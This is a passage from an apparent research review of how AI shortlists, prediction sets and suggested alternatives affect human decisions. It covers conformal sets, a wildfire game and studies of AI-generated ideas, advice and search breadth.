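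Participants did not seem to notice when the sets helped. At the end, the researchers asked participants how much of their earnings they would give up to have the same display again. They offered similar amounts for every kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the conformal sets. User demand may therefore be a poor guide to which kind of list improves decisions.

### Freedom to leave the set

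In both of these experiments, people could choose an answer outside the set. Zhang and colleagues allowed this because even a wrong suggestion can be a clue. For example, someone who sees three breeds of terrier on a list may realise that the dog is a fourth breed.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take the opposite view. If the set is optional, success depends on people learning when to leave it, and research on AI advice has not found a dependable way to teach this. The designer can control how often the set misleads people if they are required to choose from it. In their experiment, participants made 194,407 predictions about images with 16 possible labels. They were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, even though the optional version also encouraged them to do so.

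Under the coverage formula, the case for requiring people to choose from the AI's options depends heavily on coverage, or how often those options include the correct answer. If coverage is 95% and people find 20% of the correct answers the AI left out, letting them choose outside the options gains one percentage point of accuracy. A fall of about 1.1 points in their accuracy on the other cases would cancel that gain. At 75% coverage, it would take a fall of about 6.7 points.

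De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain the result with a count from the same experiment. When the sets were optional, people found a correct answer that the set had left out less often than they failed to choose one that it included. The count is only suggestive, because in some of those failures people chose a wrong answer from within the set, which a compulsory set would not have prevented.

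A compulsory set also makes it easier to find the best coverage for real people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, and that someone who fails with a set would also have failed with a larger one. Under this assumption, each observed choice provides information about many thresholds, so the designer needs far fewer trials than if each threshold were tested separately.

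### Capping the harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person would have answered correctly without a prediction set but answers incorrectly with one. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because the same person cannot make the same decision for the first time both with and without the set.

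If the assumption about smaller sets holds, the designer can avoid this problem. Shrinking a set then never hurts someone as long as the right answer stays in it, so harm occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the set lacks the right answer. The designer can count these cases without showing anyone a set, by collecting people's unaided answers and checking which correct ones the sets would have excluded. A variant of conformal prediction then adjusts the threshold to keep the expected frequency of harm below a chosen limit.

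For example, suppose people alone would solve 60% of the cases in which the set lacks the answer. To limit harm to 1% of all cases, coverage must be at least 1 − 0.01/0.60 = 98.3%. Coverage that high usually requires longer sets, and the researchers found the resulting trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two experiments with people. They acknowledge that the underlying assumption is impossible to verify. It would fail if, for instance, someone overlooked a wrong answer on a long list but noticed it on a short one.

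### Building the set for the person who will use it

Conformal prediction adds answers in the order the AI ranks them, regardless of which answers people tend to confuse. De Toni and colleagues show how harmful this can be with an example of three possible answers, which have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first is correct, the expert guesses, picking each answer a third of the time. When the second or third is correct, she picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first, so she never confuses the second with the third.

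| Set | How often the expert is right |
|---|---|
| First only | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three of these sets, because it never leaves out an answer while including one it rates as less probable. The best set omits the answer the AI rates as most probable. Its coverage is only 60%, but the expert is right whenever the set contains the correct answer. The navigation app also helped a driver by leaving out options, but it showed her the best route along with the worst.

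The example also shows why a limit on harm matters. The first answer is correct in 40% of cases, and without help the expert identifies it in a third of those, or 13.3% of all cases. With the best set, she gets all of these wrong but gets right 24% of all cases that she would otherwise have missed, so her accuracy is 10.7 points higher than with all three answers. If the first answer is a dangerous disease, few people would accept that trade.

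Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, and so is finding one guaranteed to come close. De Toni and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. At each step, it adds to the set the answer that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, and it keeps the best set found along the way. The estimate combines the AI's probabilities with a table of how often people mistake each answer for each of the others.

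Tests of the method used distorted photos and simulated experts whose error rates came from real people. At the strongest distortion, the simulated expert was right 60.3% of the time alone and the AI 79.2%. Together they reached 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the greedy ones. At the weakest distortion, they reached 95.7% with either kind of set. In a separate test with artificial data, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal ones, but they were only a third to half as likely to contain both the right answer and the one the expert most often mistook for it.

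The gain over conformal prediction is small, and the test favours the greedy method because the simulated experts made choices exactly as the method assumed. Real people may choose differently when some answers have been removed. The designer also needs enough data on people's past errors to fill in the table, and a table that averages over many people may not fit any individual well.

### Narrowing the actions in a wildfire game

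In all these tasks, each case is independent, but in many real decisions one choice affects which options are available later. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. Their 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire.

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of which are burning. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile. The other burning tiles may then set fire to their neighbours, and this is more likely where the forest is denser. A tile left burning burns out after three steps. Extinguished and burnt-out tiles cannot catch fire again, so the player tries to stop the fire where it would spread furthest. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

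The AI learned the game from 150,000 simulated rounds. It estimates how good it would be to put out each burning tile, and the system rescales these estimates so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may then choose only among tiles whose value is within ε of the best. Suppose five tiles have the values 1.00, 0.96, 0.90, 0.55 and 0:

| ε | Tiles the player may choose |
|---|---|
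| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00, 0.96 |
| 0.12 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.90, 0.55 |
| 1 | all five |

At ε = 0 the AI in effect plays alone, and at ε = 1 the person does. For values in between, the number of tiles depends on the situation, as with conformal sets. The player has more tiles to choose from when the AI rates several almost equally, and fewer when it rates one well above the rest. Unlike conformal prediction, this rule comes with no guarantee that the best tile is in the set.

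The system also adds a small random amount, about 0.008 on average, to the value of every tile except the best. This makes a tile's chance of entering the set rise gradually as ε increases, whereas a tile worth 0.90 would otherwise enter suddenly when ε reached 0.10. A small change in ε can therefore change players' average results only by a limited amount. The researchers prove this property and use it to search for the best ε.

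The search first divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and has people play several rounds at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75. If one midpoint does much worse than the other, the algorithm discards the half around it, because no other value in that half can do enough better to make up the difference. It then splits each remaining interval in two and tests each new midpoint with four times as many rounds. The margin for discarding an interval shrinks along with the intervals, so the search concentrates on the most promising values.

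With the best ε, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The best values lay between 0.08 and 0.12, close to full automation. The measure counts the tiles that catch fire and gives slightly less weight to later losses, so 29.65% better means roughly 30% less forest lost. By the same calculation, the AI alone would lose about 28% less than people alone, so most of the improvement came from the AI and the players' choices added a small further gain.

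That further gain is still complementarity, and the difference from the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, Straitouri and colleagues used the same rounds to pick the best values of ε and to measure their advantage. Those values may have scored highest partly by luck, so their true advantage over the AI could be smaller than 2.31%.

### Why tuning cannot lose on average

The range of ε includes both full automation and full freedom, so the best value of ε must do at least as well on average as the AI alone and the person alone. Tuning does not guarantee complementarity, where the hybrid does better than both. If people only ever made the AI's choices worse, the best value would be 0 and the person would have no say.

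This guarantee holds for the true best ε, and finding that value takes many rounds. The researchers tested their search algorithm on recorded results instead of running it with new players. The algorithm beat a simpler method that divided its trials evenly over 100 values, but the run they show in detail used 30,000 trials, almost twice the 16,000 rounds that people had played. A hospital or fire service could not experiment on that scale with real decisions. The guarantee also covers only averages, so the tuned system can still do worse than the person in a particular round. A new group of users may also need a different ε.

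It is also unclear how far results from a toy game apply to real fires. The AI trained in a perfect simulation of the fire, which no real fire service has. Players saw the same map as the AI, whereas a real commander might know that a road is blocked or a crew is exhausted. Such knowledge could make the person's contribution much larger, but a compulsory set could also exclude the action the commander would choose because of it. Straitouri and colleagues list further limitations: they used a single ε for all situations, their method works only with separate actions, not continuous quantities such as a dose, and they did not consider safety or fairness.

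### What a person should do with a set

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a prediction set shows which answers remain but not how to choose among them. If an AI gives accurate probabilities and the person knows nothing more than the AI does, the best decision is to take the action with the best expected result. A set provides no equally clear rule, because it does not show which of its answers are more credible.

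Suppose a doctor knows that half of similar patients have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C, and an AI with 95% coverage gives her a set containing B and C. She could split the 95% between B and C in proportion to how common they are, which makes B 63% likely and C 32%. She could ignore those frequencies and treat B and C as equally likely. Or she could compare each treatment's worst outcome across B and C, and choose the treatment whose worst outcome is least bad. The three approaches can lead to three different treatments.

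None of them is right for everyone. The first applies the 95% to this particular set, although it is only an average over many sets. To get the probabilities right, the doctor would need to know how often patients with this exact set turned out to have each condition. The third is optimal for someone who wants the best result in the worst case, as Kiyani and colleagues proved, but it may be too cautious for routine decisions. In practice, people vary in how they use a set. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants reported settling on their own answer first and then checking whether it was in the set, while others read the set first to decide what to look for in the photo.

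Sets can still help people despite this objection. People in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues improved without any instructions on how to choose from a set. Hullman and colleagues accept that sets may help, since people may not use probabilities perfectly either. But they worry that nobody can predict from the coverage alone how much a set will help.

A designer who tunes the threshold or ε for compulsory sets does not need to know how people choose from a set, only which sets lead to the best results. Hullman and colleagues warn that settings found this way may stop working after slight changes in the decision or the people making it. If some users check their own answer against the set and others read the set first, a threshold tuned on one group may not suit the other. A threshold may also become unsuitable when the harm from errors changes, because tuning for accuracy counts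 a missed melanoma and a missed rash as equally bad.

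## Letting an AI add alternatives

An AI that adds alternatives leaves the person with every option they already had, unlike a compulsory shortlist, which can remove the right answer. The final choice can still get worse, because the person may give up a good option of their own for a worse suggestion.

An added alternative improves the choice only if it meets four conditions. It must be new to the person and better than the option they would otherwise have picked. The person must notice it and consider it seriously. They must also judge it correctly, which requires accepting better alternatives and rejecting worse ones.

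Suppose an AI gives each of 200 people one suggestion, which is new to 120 of them. It is better than the person's own choice for 48 of these people and worse for 72. Three-quarters of each group consider it seriously, which leaves 36 people with a better suggestion and 54 with a worse one. The result now depends on how often people judge correctly:

| Share who judge correctly | Switch to a better option | Switch to a worse option | Total who take the suggestion | Gainers minus losers |
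|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 18 | 27 | 45 | −9 |
| 2/3 | 24 | 18 | 42 | +6 |
| 5/6 | 30 | 9 | 39 | +21 |

Uptake is nearly the same in every row and falls slightly as judgement improves. Yet people who guess do worse with the AI, while good judges clearly gain. If gains and losses are equally large, people benefit only when their rate of correct judgements exceeds the share of new suggestions that are worse, which is 60% here. Presenting the suggestion more prominently makes the net gain or loss larger. If all 120 people considered it, the guessers' net loss would grow from 9 to 12.

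### Suggestions that are not new or not good

When an AI adds alternatives, a person keeps the options they have already thought of but may miss others they would have found unaided. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that language models tend to produce typical ideas, and that reading these ideas can stop people from recalling others. Writing down one's own options before asking the AI should reduce this loss.

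The stage at which the AI enters the process also matters. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomised trial in which 305 MBA students worked on a strategic problem. Using a language model led them to generate more alternatives. Those alternatives became less strategically focused when students also used the model to define the problem, but not when they used it only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers suspect that the model's framing of the problem anchored the search that followed. Neither measure shows whether the students had a better option to choose from.

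Evidence on the quality of AI ideas is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton reports an early comparison of product ideas in which the average purchase probability was 47% for ChatGPT's ideas and 40% for people's. But PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn’t outshined humans in creative idea generation* reports that when de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled studies of creative idea generation, they found no consistent advantage for AI or people. A few studies with especially large effects accounted for most of the differences.

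The person needs only one good option, so the average quality of the options is not all that matters. As *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains, the quality of the best idea in a pool depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary. Suppose an AI's ideas are on average 0.2 standard deviations better than people's but vary only 80% as much. If quality is normally distributed, the best of ten human ideas is 1.54 standard deviations above the human average, while the best of ten AI ideas is 1.43 above it and the best of twenty is 1.69 above it. More ideas can therefore make up for less variety, but only if the person can identify the best one.

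### A third life path from a simulated future self

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a system that adds an option to a major life decision. The 192 participants were 18 to 28 years old and lived in the United States. Each named an important decision they were unsure about and two options for it, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. About 80% of the decisions concerned education, careers or relocation.

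Participants also described their goals and values and supplied a photo and a voice recording. The system used these to build avatars of the participant 30 years older, with an aged face and a cloned voice. A language model wrote each avatar's memories of life after choosing one of the options and generated what it said in a spoken conversation. Depending on their group, participants talked to an avatar for one of their two options, avatars for both, or avatars for both plus one for an option the system had added. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

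The system identified the kind of decision each participant faced and generated an additional option of that kind that fit their answers. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who wanted to teach might meet an avatar of themselves as a bioengineering professor. In the three-avatar group, 8 of 40 people (20.0%) ended up preferring the added option. In the control group, 1 of 37 (2.7%) ended up preferring something other than their own two options. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the counts are small.

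This uptake shows that people noticed the added option and that some found it attractive, but not that they chose better. The designers had every avatar present the best realistic version of its path, so participants heard from a fulfilled professor but never from an academic who had failed to find a post. Avatars also changed minds without adding a new option. Among people who met avatars for both of their original options, 34.2% switched from one to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. No group read about a third option in plain text, so the experiment cannot separate the appeal of the new option from the persuasiveness of the avatar.

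Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded preferences immediately after the session, before participants could experience the consequences of a decision. Participants who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. The avatars reduced participants' inner conflict about the decision no more than ordinary reflection did.

People also choose added alternatives in moral dilemmas. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), participants chose among four options, two of which were a compromise and a reframing of the problem. They picked one of these two 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the two sources covered different dilemmas, so the similar figures are weak evidence that the alternatives were equally good.

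### Songs from memory and songs from GPT-4o

*Preference-Aligned Options from Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline* (Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kobe University study of a much smaller decision. The study asked 56 younger adults, aged 21 on average, and 74 older adults, aged 74 on average, to choose a song for a road trip and one for a spacecraft journey. Participants first had five minutes to write down suitable songs from memory, and then picked one. Later, GPT-4o suggested five songs with video links, based on a questionnaire about their musical taste. Participants picked one of these or asked for more.

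Both age groups found choosing easier with the AI's songs, especially for the unfamiliar space journey. Their satisfaction with the chosen song did not change significantly. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest this means participants kept their autonomy, but a satisfaction rating doesn't measure autonomy.

The extra options may help most when people recall few of their own. Older adults recalled fewer songs than younger ones. When participants chose from memory, those who recalled more songs were somewhat more satisfied (correlations of 0.26 for the road trip and 0.23 for the space journey) and found the choice easier. Neither link was significant when they chose from the AI's songs. Younger adults who had recalled many songs for the space journey were less satisfied with their choice from the AI's list (a correlation of −0.34). One possible reason is that the AI's songs replaced the remembered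 ones, so people with a good list of their own had more to lose. Letting participants choose from both lists together would have better isolated the effect of adding options.

Ishibashi and colleagues also had everyone choose from memory first. Practice and the chance to listen to the songs may each have made the second choice easier, so we cannot attribute the lower difficulty to the AI's options alone.

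### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues evaluated an AI adviser in Kenya by its effect on revenues and profits, a harder test than satisfaction. A randomly selected half of 640 entrepreneurs could consult a version of GPT-4 through WhatsApp, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes in *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. The other half received standard business guides. The adviser answered every question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the average entrepreneur accumulated nearly two dozen suggestions.

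Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect on revenues and profits. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser's effect differed by how well businesses were doing before the experiment. The adviser made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. An earlier abstract for the SIE Workshop put the stronger businesses' gain at just over 20%, but the direction of the split was the same.

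The explanation has changed more. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, covered an early version and attributed the losses to weaker entrepreneurs asking more complex questions, which were perhaps beyond the adviser's ability. In the published version, differences in the questions or the advice do not appear to explain the split. The two groups received similar suggestions but acted on different ones. Weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, offering discounts or spending on advertising, which can reduce margins or add costs without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger entrepreneurs more often made changes that suited their business. One found a way to get backup power during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafé.

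Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice. In terms of the example with 200 people, they fell below the accuracy at which suggestions start to help. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions people carried out. Stronger entrepreneurs may also have been better at carrying out suggestions, or had more money to do so. The same suggestion can also help one business and hurt another, since a discount that brings one shop new customers may wipe out another's profit.

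### Strategies that experts rated

For business strategies, expert ratings can separate what people believe about their choice from how good it looks to others. In the experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes*, 976 managers devised a strategy for a technology start-up that would be profitable and halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system of three AI assistants that guides users through building and testing a theory of why their business would succeed. Two experts rated all the strategies before and after revision, without knowing which group they came from. The table gives the changes relative to managers who worked alone:

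| Outcome | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03, not significant |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points, not significant |
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points (p = 0.057) | +3.3 points |
| Managers' confidence in their theory (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

GPT-4o improved the strategies modestly. Aristotle raised managers' expectations for their plans more than GPT-4o did, but it did not improve the average strategy. Managers who compared the tools by how promising their own plans looked would therefore have preferred Aristotle, the less useful tool.

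Here too, the effects varied between users. Among the 184 managers with at least ten years' experience, Aristotle raised expert-rated quality by 0.42 points. Among the 113 participants with a PhD, it raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points without a significant improvement in quality. These subgroups are small and the analysis was exploratory, but the result for experienced managers resembles the one for Kenya's stronger businesses.

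The experiment measured the combined effect of new ideas, feedback and help with writing. Some of GPT-4o's extra 0.26 points may have come from more polished writing, because evaluators can mistake fluency for quality, as De Freitas and colleagues point out.

### Picking the best idea from a list

Fluency is one of several reasons people may pick the wrong idea, and the number of options is another. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a case study of novice music production, describes students who felt overwhelmed by the number of AI-generated options. One said that at first every idea seemed good. Another liked the fifth beat and disregarded the rest. These are anecdotes, but they show that a beginner can fail to benefit from a long list by having no standard for comparing the options or by stopping before reaching the better ones.

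Presentation can sway experts too. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research proposals. When both proposals came from similarly rated systems, the experts preferred the longer one in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The preference is slight, and part of it may be justified, because a longer proposal can contain more of the detail that makes an idea workable.

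A greater difficulty is that the quality of an idea often becomes clear only when someone carries it out. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), experts rated AI-generated research ideas more novel than human ones (5.64 against 4.84). For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experienced researchers then carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, spending around 100 hours on each. Fifty-eight reviewers assessed the finished projects.

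The reviewers of finished projects could look at experimental results, while those who judged only the ideas often had to speculate about them. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, so those changes probably don't explain the drop in scores between the two stages. A person choosing from an AI's list is normally judging only ideas, as the first reviewers were. An idea that looks most novel on paper may lose that advantage after someone has spent 100 hours carrying it out.

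### Is selection the limiting step?

AI has made it so easy to generate ideas that choosing among them may now seem to be what limits people. Testing this would require comparing two kinds of loss. The loss from generation is the gap between the best option available anywhere and the best option on the list. The loss from selection is the gap between the best option on the list and the one the person chooses.

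Failures of selection, in which people choose wrongly although the right answer is among their options, are easy to count in tasks with known answers. They made up at least four-fifths of the errors that people made with conformal sets in the emotion task of Cresswell and colleagues. For business ideas and life choices, they can be counted only if someone evaluates the options people rejected as well as those they chose.

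Helping people judge can improve decisions even when the options stay the same. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with groups that had to pick the right candidate. Groups succeeded 56.5% of the time when a language model facilitated their discussion, compared with 32.6% without help. Poor selection held the unaided groups back, although they were choosing among given candidates rather than an AI's ideas.

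*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites contrary evidence. In a coding experiment, contributors built on each other's work in a chain. The outcome was no worse when an AI replaced the human who selected among the results, provided that a human still wrote the instructions. This held even though the AI gave inflated ratings and favoured its own output. Humans seem to have contributed by deciding what to make, which is part of generating options.

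Siebert and Keeney showed that thinking about objectives helps people find alternatives, so an AI could help by listing objectives first. *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement*, published by In Business Phoenix, reports that Keeney judged two such lists better than most individuals could create but unfit for a quality decision analysis. An analysis should include only the fundamental objectives, and the AI had not separated these from the rest. De Freitas and colleagues write that some of the most novel product ideas come from users with extreme needs, whose practical experience was never written down. If an AI misses such an idea, a person choosing from its list cannot select it.

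The claim fits the Kenyan experiment, in which stronger entrepreneurs seem to have found useful suggestions among advice that left weaker ones worse off. It fits less well when the best alternative depends on local or practical knowledge that the AI lacks.

### Using AI to help with selection

Researchers have studied selection less than generation. Of the 28 studies in *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) that included a stage for evaluating and selecting among several ideas, only four used a language model for that stage.

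AI evaluations of ideas are more useful when many are combined. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked two sets of 60 business models. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts' rankings. A person could use such a combined ranking to decide which ideas to examine closely, though agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked business would succeed.

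Kireyev and colleagues tested a similar idea on 153 contests with more than 74,000 submissions, according to De Freitas and colleagues. With a model that combined AI ratings with past expert ratings, reviewers could have found every finalist by reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if they had sorted them by the experts' average score. Most of this reduction came from weighting the human ratings better, and little came from the AI's own ratings.

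Explanations can undo the benefit of AI advice. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations without AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and a written rationale. They warn that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more unconventional solutions with high potential. De Freitas and colleagues summarise a field experiment that Lane and colleagues reported in 2026, in which recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with unaided human judgement. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but removed the improvement. Evaluators with rationales engaged less with the submissions, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases, where their own judgement would have been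 most valuable.

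## How AI options change the breadth of search

An AI can improve a person's choice while changing how widely they search before choosing. *Search breadth* is the number and variety of options and sources a person considers. *Collective diversity* is how much choices or ideas differ between people. An AI can raise one of these while lowering the other.

Suppose a hundred people ask an AI for twelve films, and all get the same list, with two films from each of six genres. Each person may consider more films and more genres than they would have thought of alone. But the hundred lists are identical, so there is no collective diversity. If the AI instead gives each person a different set of twelve films from their favourite genre, the lists differ, but each covers only one genre.

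### How researchers measure breadth

The simplest measures of search breadth are counts. In NIM's market research study *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 people in the United States used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks. A custom browser recorded their searches, time spent and websites visited. Query counts alone can mislead, because one search engine query returns links to many sources, while one chatbot query may return a single answer.

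To measure how different the options are, researchers can sort them into categories and calculate how evenly they are spread. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, use normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. The result is 0 if all choices fall into one category and 1 if they are spread evenly across all k. With six genres, twelve films spread evenly score 1, while ten action films and two comedies score 0.25.

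Other researchers use text embeddings. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, which works like a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.

This measure also reflects wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, which had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were phrased differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a language model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Embeddings may therefore exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than an AI's.

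Researchers measure collective diversity by comparing people with one another, for example by counting how many ideas only one person had. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports several measures taken from the same drawings. Participants saw an example design and then sketched their own ideas with no aid, with Google Image Search or with AI-generated images. The researchers counted each person's sketches and the different types among them, and measured how rarely other participants drew the same type. They also scored *design fixation*, the tendency to stay close to an example, by counting how many of 14 features of the example reappeared in each sketch. Someone who draws twenty sketches that all keep those features has searched very little, despite producing many options.

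### Fewer queries and fewer checks

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business in each of five tasks. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. Since every task had two options, the experiment measured how widely people looked for information about them, not how many options they considered.

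| Average per task | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Elements in a query (out of 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Time | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Accuracy, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy, fifth task | 93% | 47% |

In the first four tasks, people with the language model were about as accurate as people without it and took half the time. The researchers had chosen the fifth task because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so the roomier vehicle appeared smaller.

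In the fifth task, 30 of the 51 people who used the language model asked only one question, and just 7 of those 30 chose correctly. All 11 people who asked four or more questions chose correctly. The people who asked several questions never received a wrong figure, and nobody who did receive one asked about it again. Most of those misled by a single answer had pasted the whole task into the tool. Breaking the problem into parts may therefore have helped people avoid the error rather than catch it, but participants decided for themselves how to search, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

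People who used the language model rated its results as just as reliable as the search engine's, and they enjoyed it much more (4.41 out of 5, against 3.10). The experiment took place in spring 2023, and assistants that look up figures and link to sources should make this mistake less often. The tendency to stop after one complete answer may change more slowly, because it comes from the user.

### How the question narrows the answers

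People can also search at length and still see only one side of a subject. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of what happens when people's questions reflect what they already believe. Someone who suspects that caffeine is unhealthy, for example, is somewhat more likely to search for its risks than its benefits. The correlation between people's prior beliefs and the direction of their search terms was modest, from 0.13 to 0.24 for six assigned topics and 0.34 when people picked a food or drink they were unsure about.

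The search terms then affected what people believed. In one study, participants read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation, although the replies also acknowledged the opposing view. In another study, 346 students searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

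In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had deliberately worded their query to confirm what they believed. Final beliefs were at least as closely tied to initial ones when people ran a second search (a correlation of 0.73) as when they ran only one (0.58). More queries therefore do not always mean a broader search.

The same effect can limit the options people see. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says shoppers who name a brand or feature in their query may not see competing products. They have then narrowed the list before any AI ranks it.

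### Better stories that resemble one another

A person who asks an AI for ideas may come away with a better one, but so may everyone else who asks. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some writers had no AI help, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas. The table compares writers who had access to AI ideas with those who did not:

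| Outcome | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (fit for the audience and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +5.2% | +5.0% |

The increase in similarity was less than one point, but the unaided writers' stories had scores spanning only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Some of the increase may reflect similar wording rather than similar plots, since Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with embeddings.

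Offering more ideas raised the ratings further but did not restore collective diversity. According to the preprint *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023), the tool sent GPT-4 the same short request for everyone with the same topic, and writers could not change it. This may be one reason diversity did not recover. Ratings improved most for writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand and hardly at all for those who had scored high.

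People's ideas converged much more in a brainstorming task that asked them to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people did this and other creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that only 6% of the toy ideas were unique among people with ChatGPT, compared with 100% among people without it. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Across five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside help does not always make ideas more alike.

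Deng and colleagues attribute the convergence to how knowledge is distributed. Each person knows a small, unusual part of what humanity knows. When asked for a fitness product idea, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows bird migration, while a software engineer who dislikes exercise might suggest turning workouts into a game. A language model learns from the writing of millions of such people, but its training merges their knowledge into a single distribution. Every conversation draws on that distribution, so a hundred users get overlapping lists of ideas.

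Within one conversation, fixation narrows the list further. A language model generates each idea based on the previous ones, so if it starts with a device that tracks progress, it will probably suggest more devices with sensors. People fixate in the same way. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples even after being told not to.

### Agents that choose for people

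Matz and colleagues studied what happens when an AI picks the options and also makes the final choice. In their main experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Two AI agents then chose the same number for each person. The generic agent knew nothing about the person, while the personalised agent had a 20-line profile based on the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations:

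| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (preference for less popular items) | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | +0.29 | −0.02, not significant |
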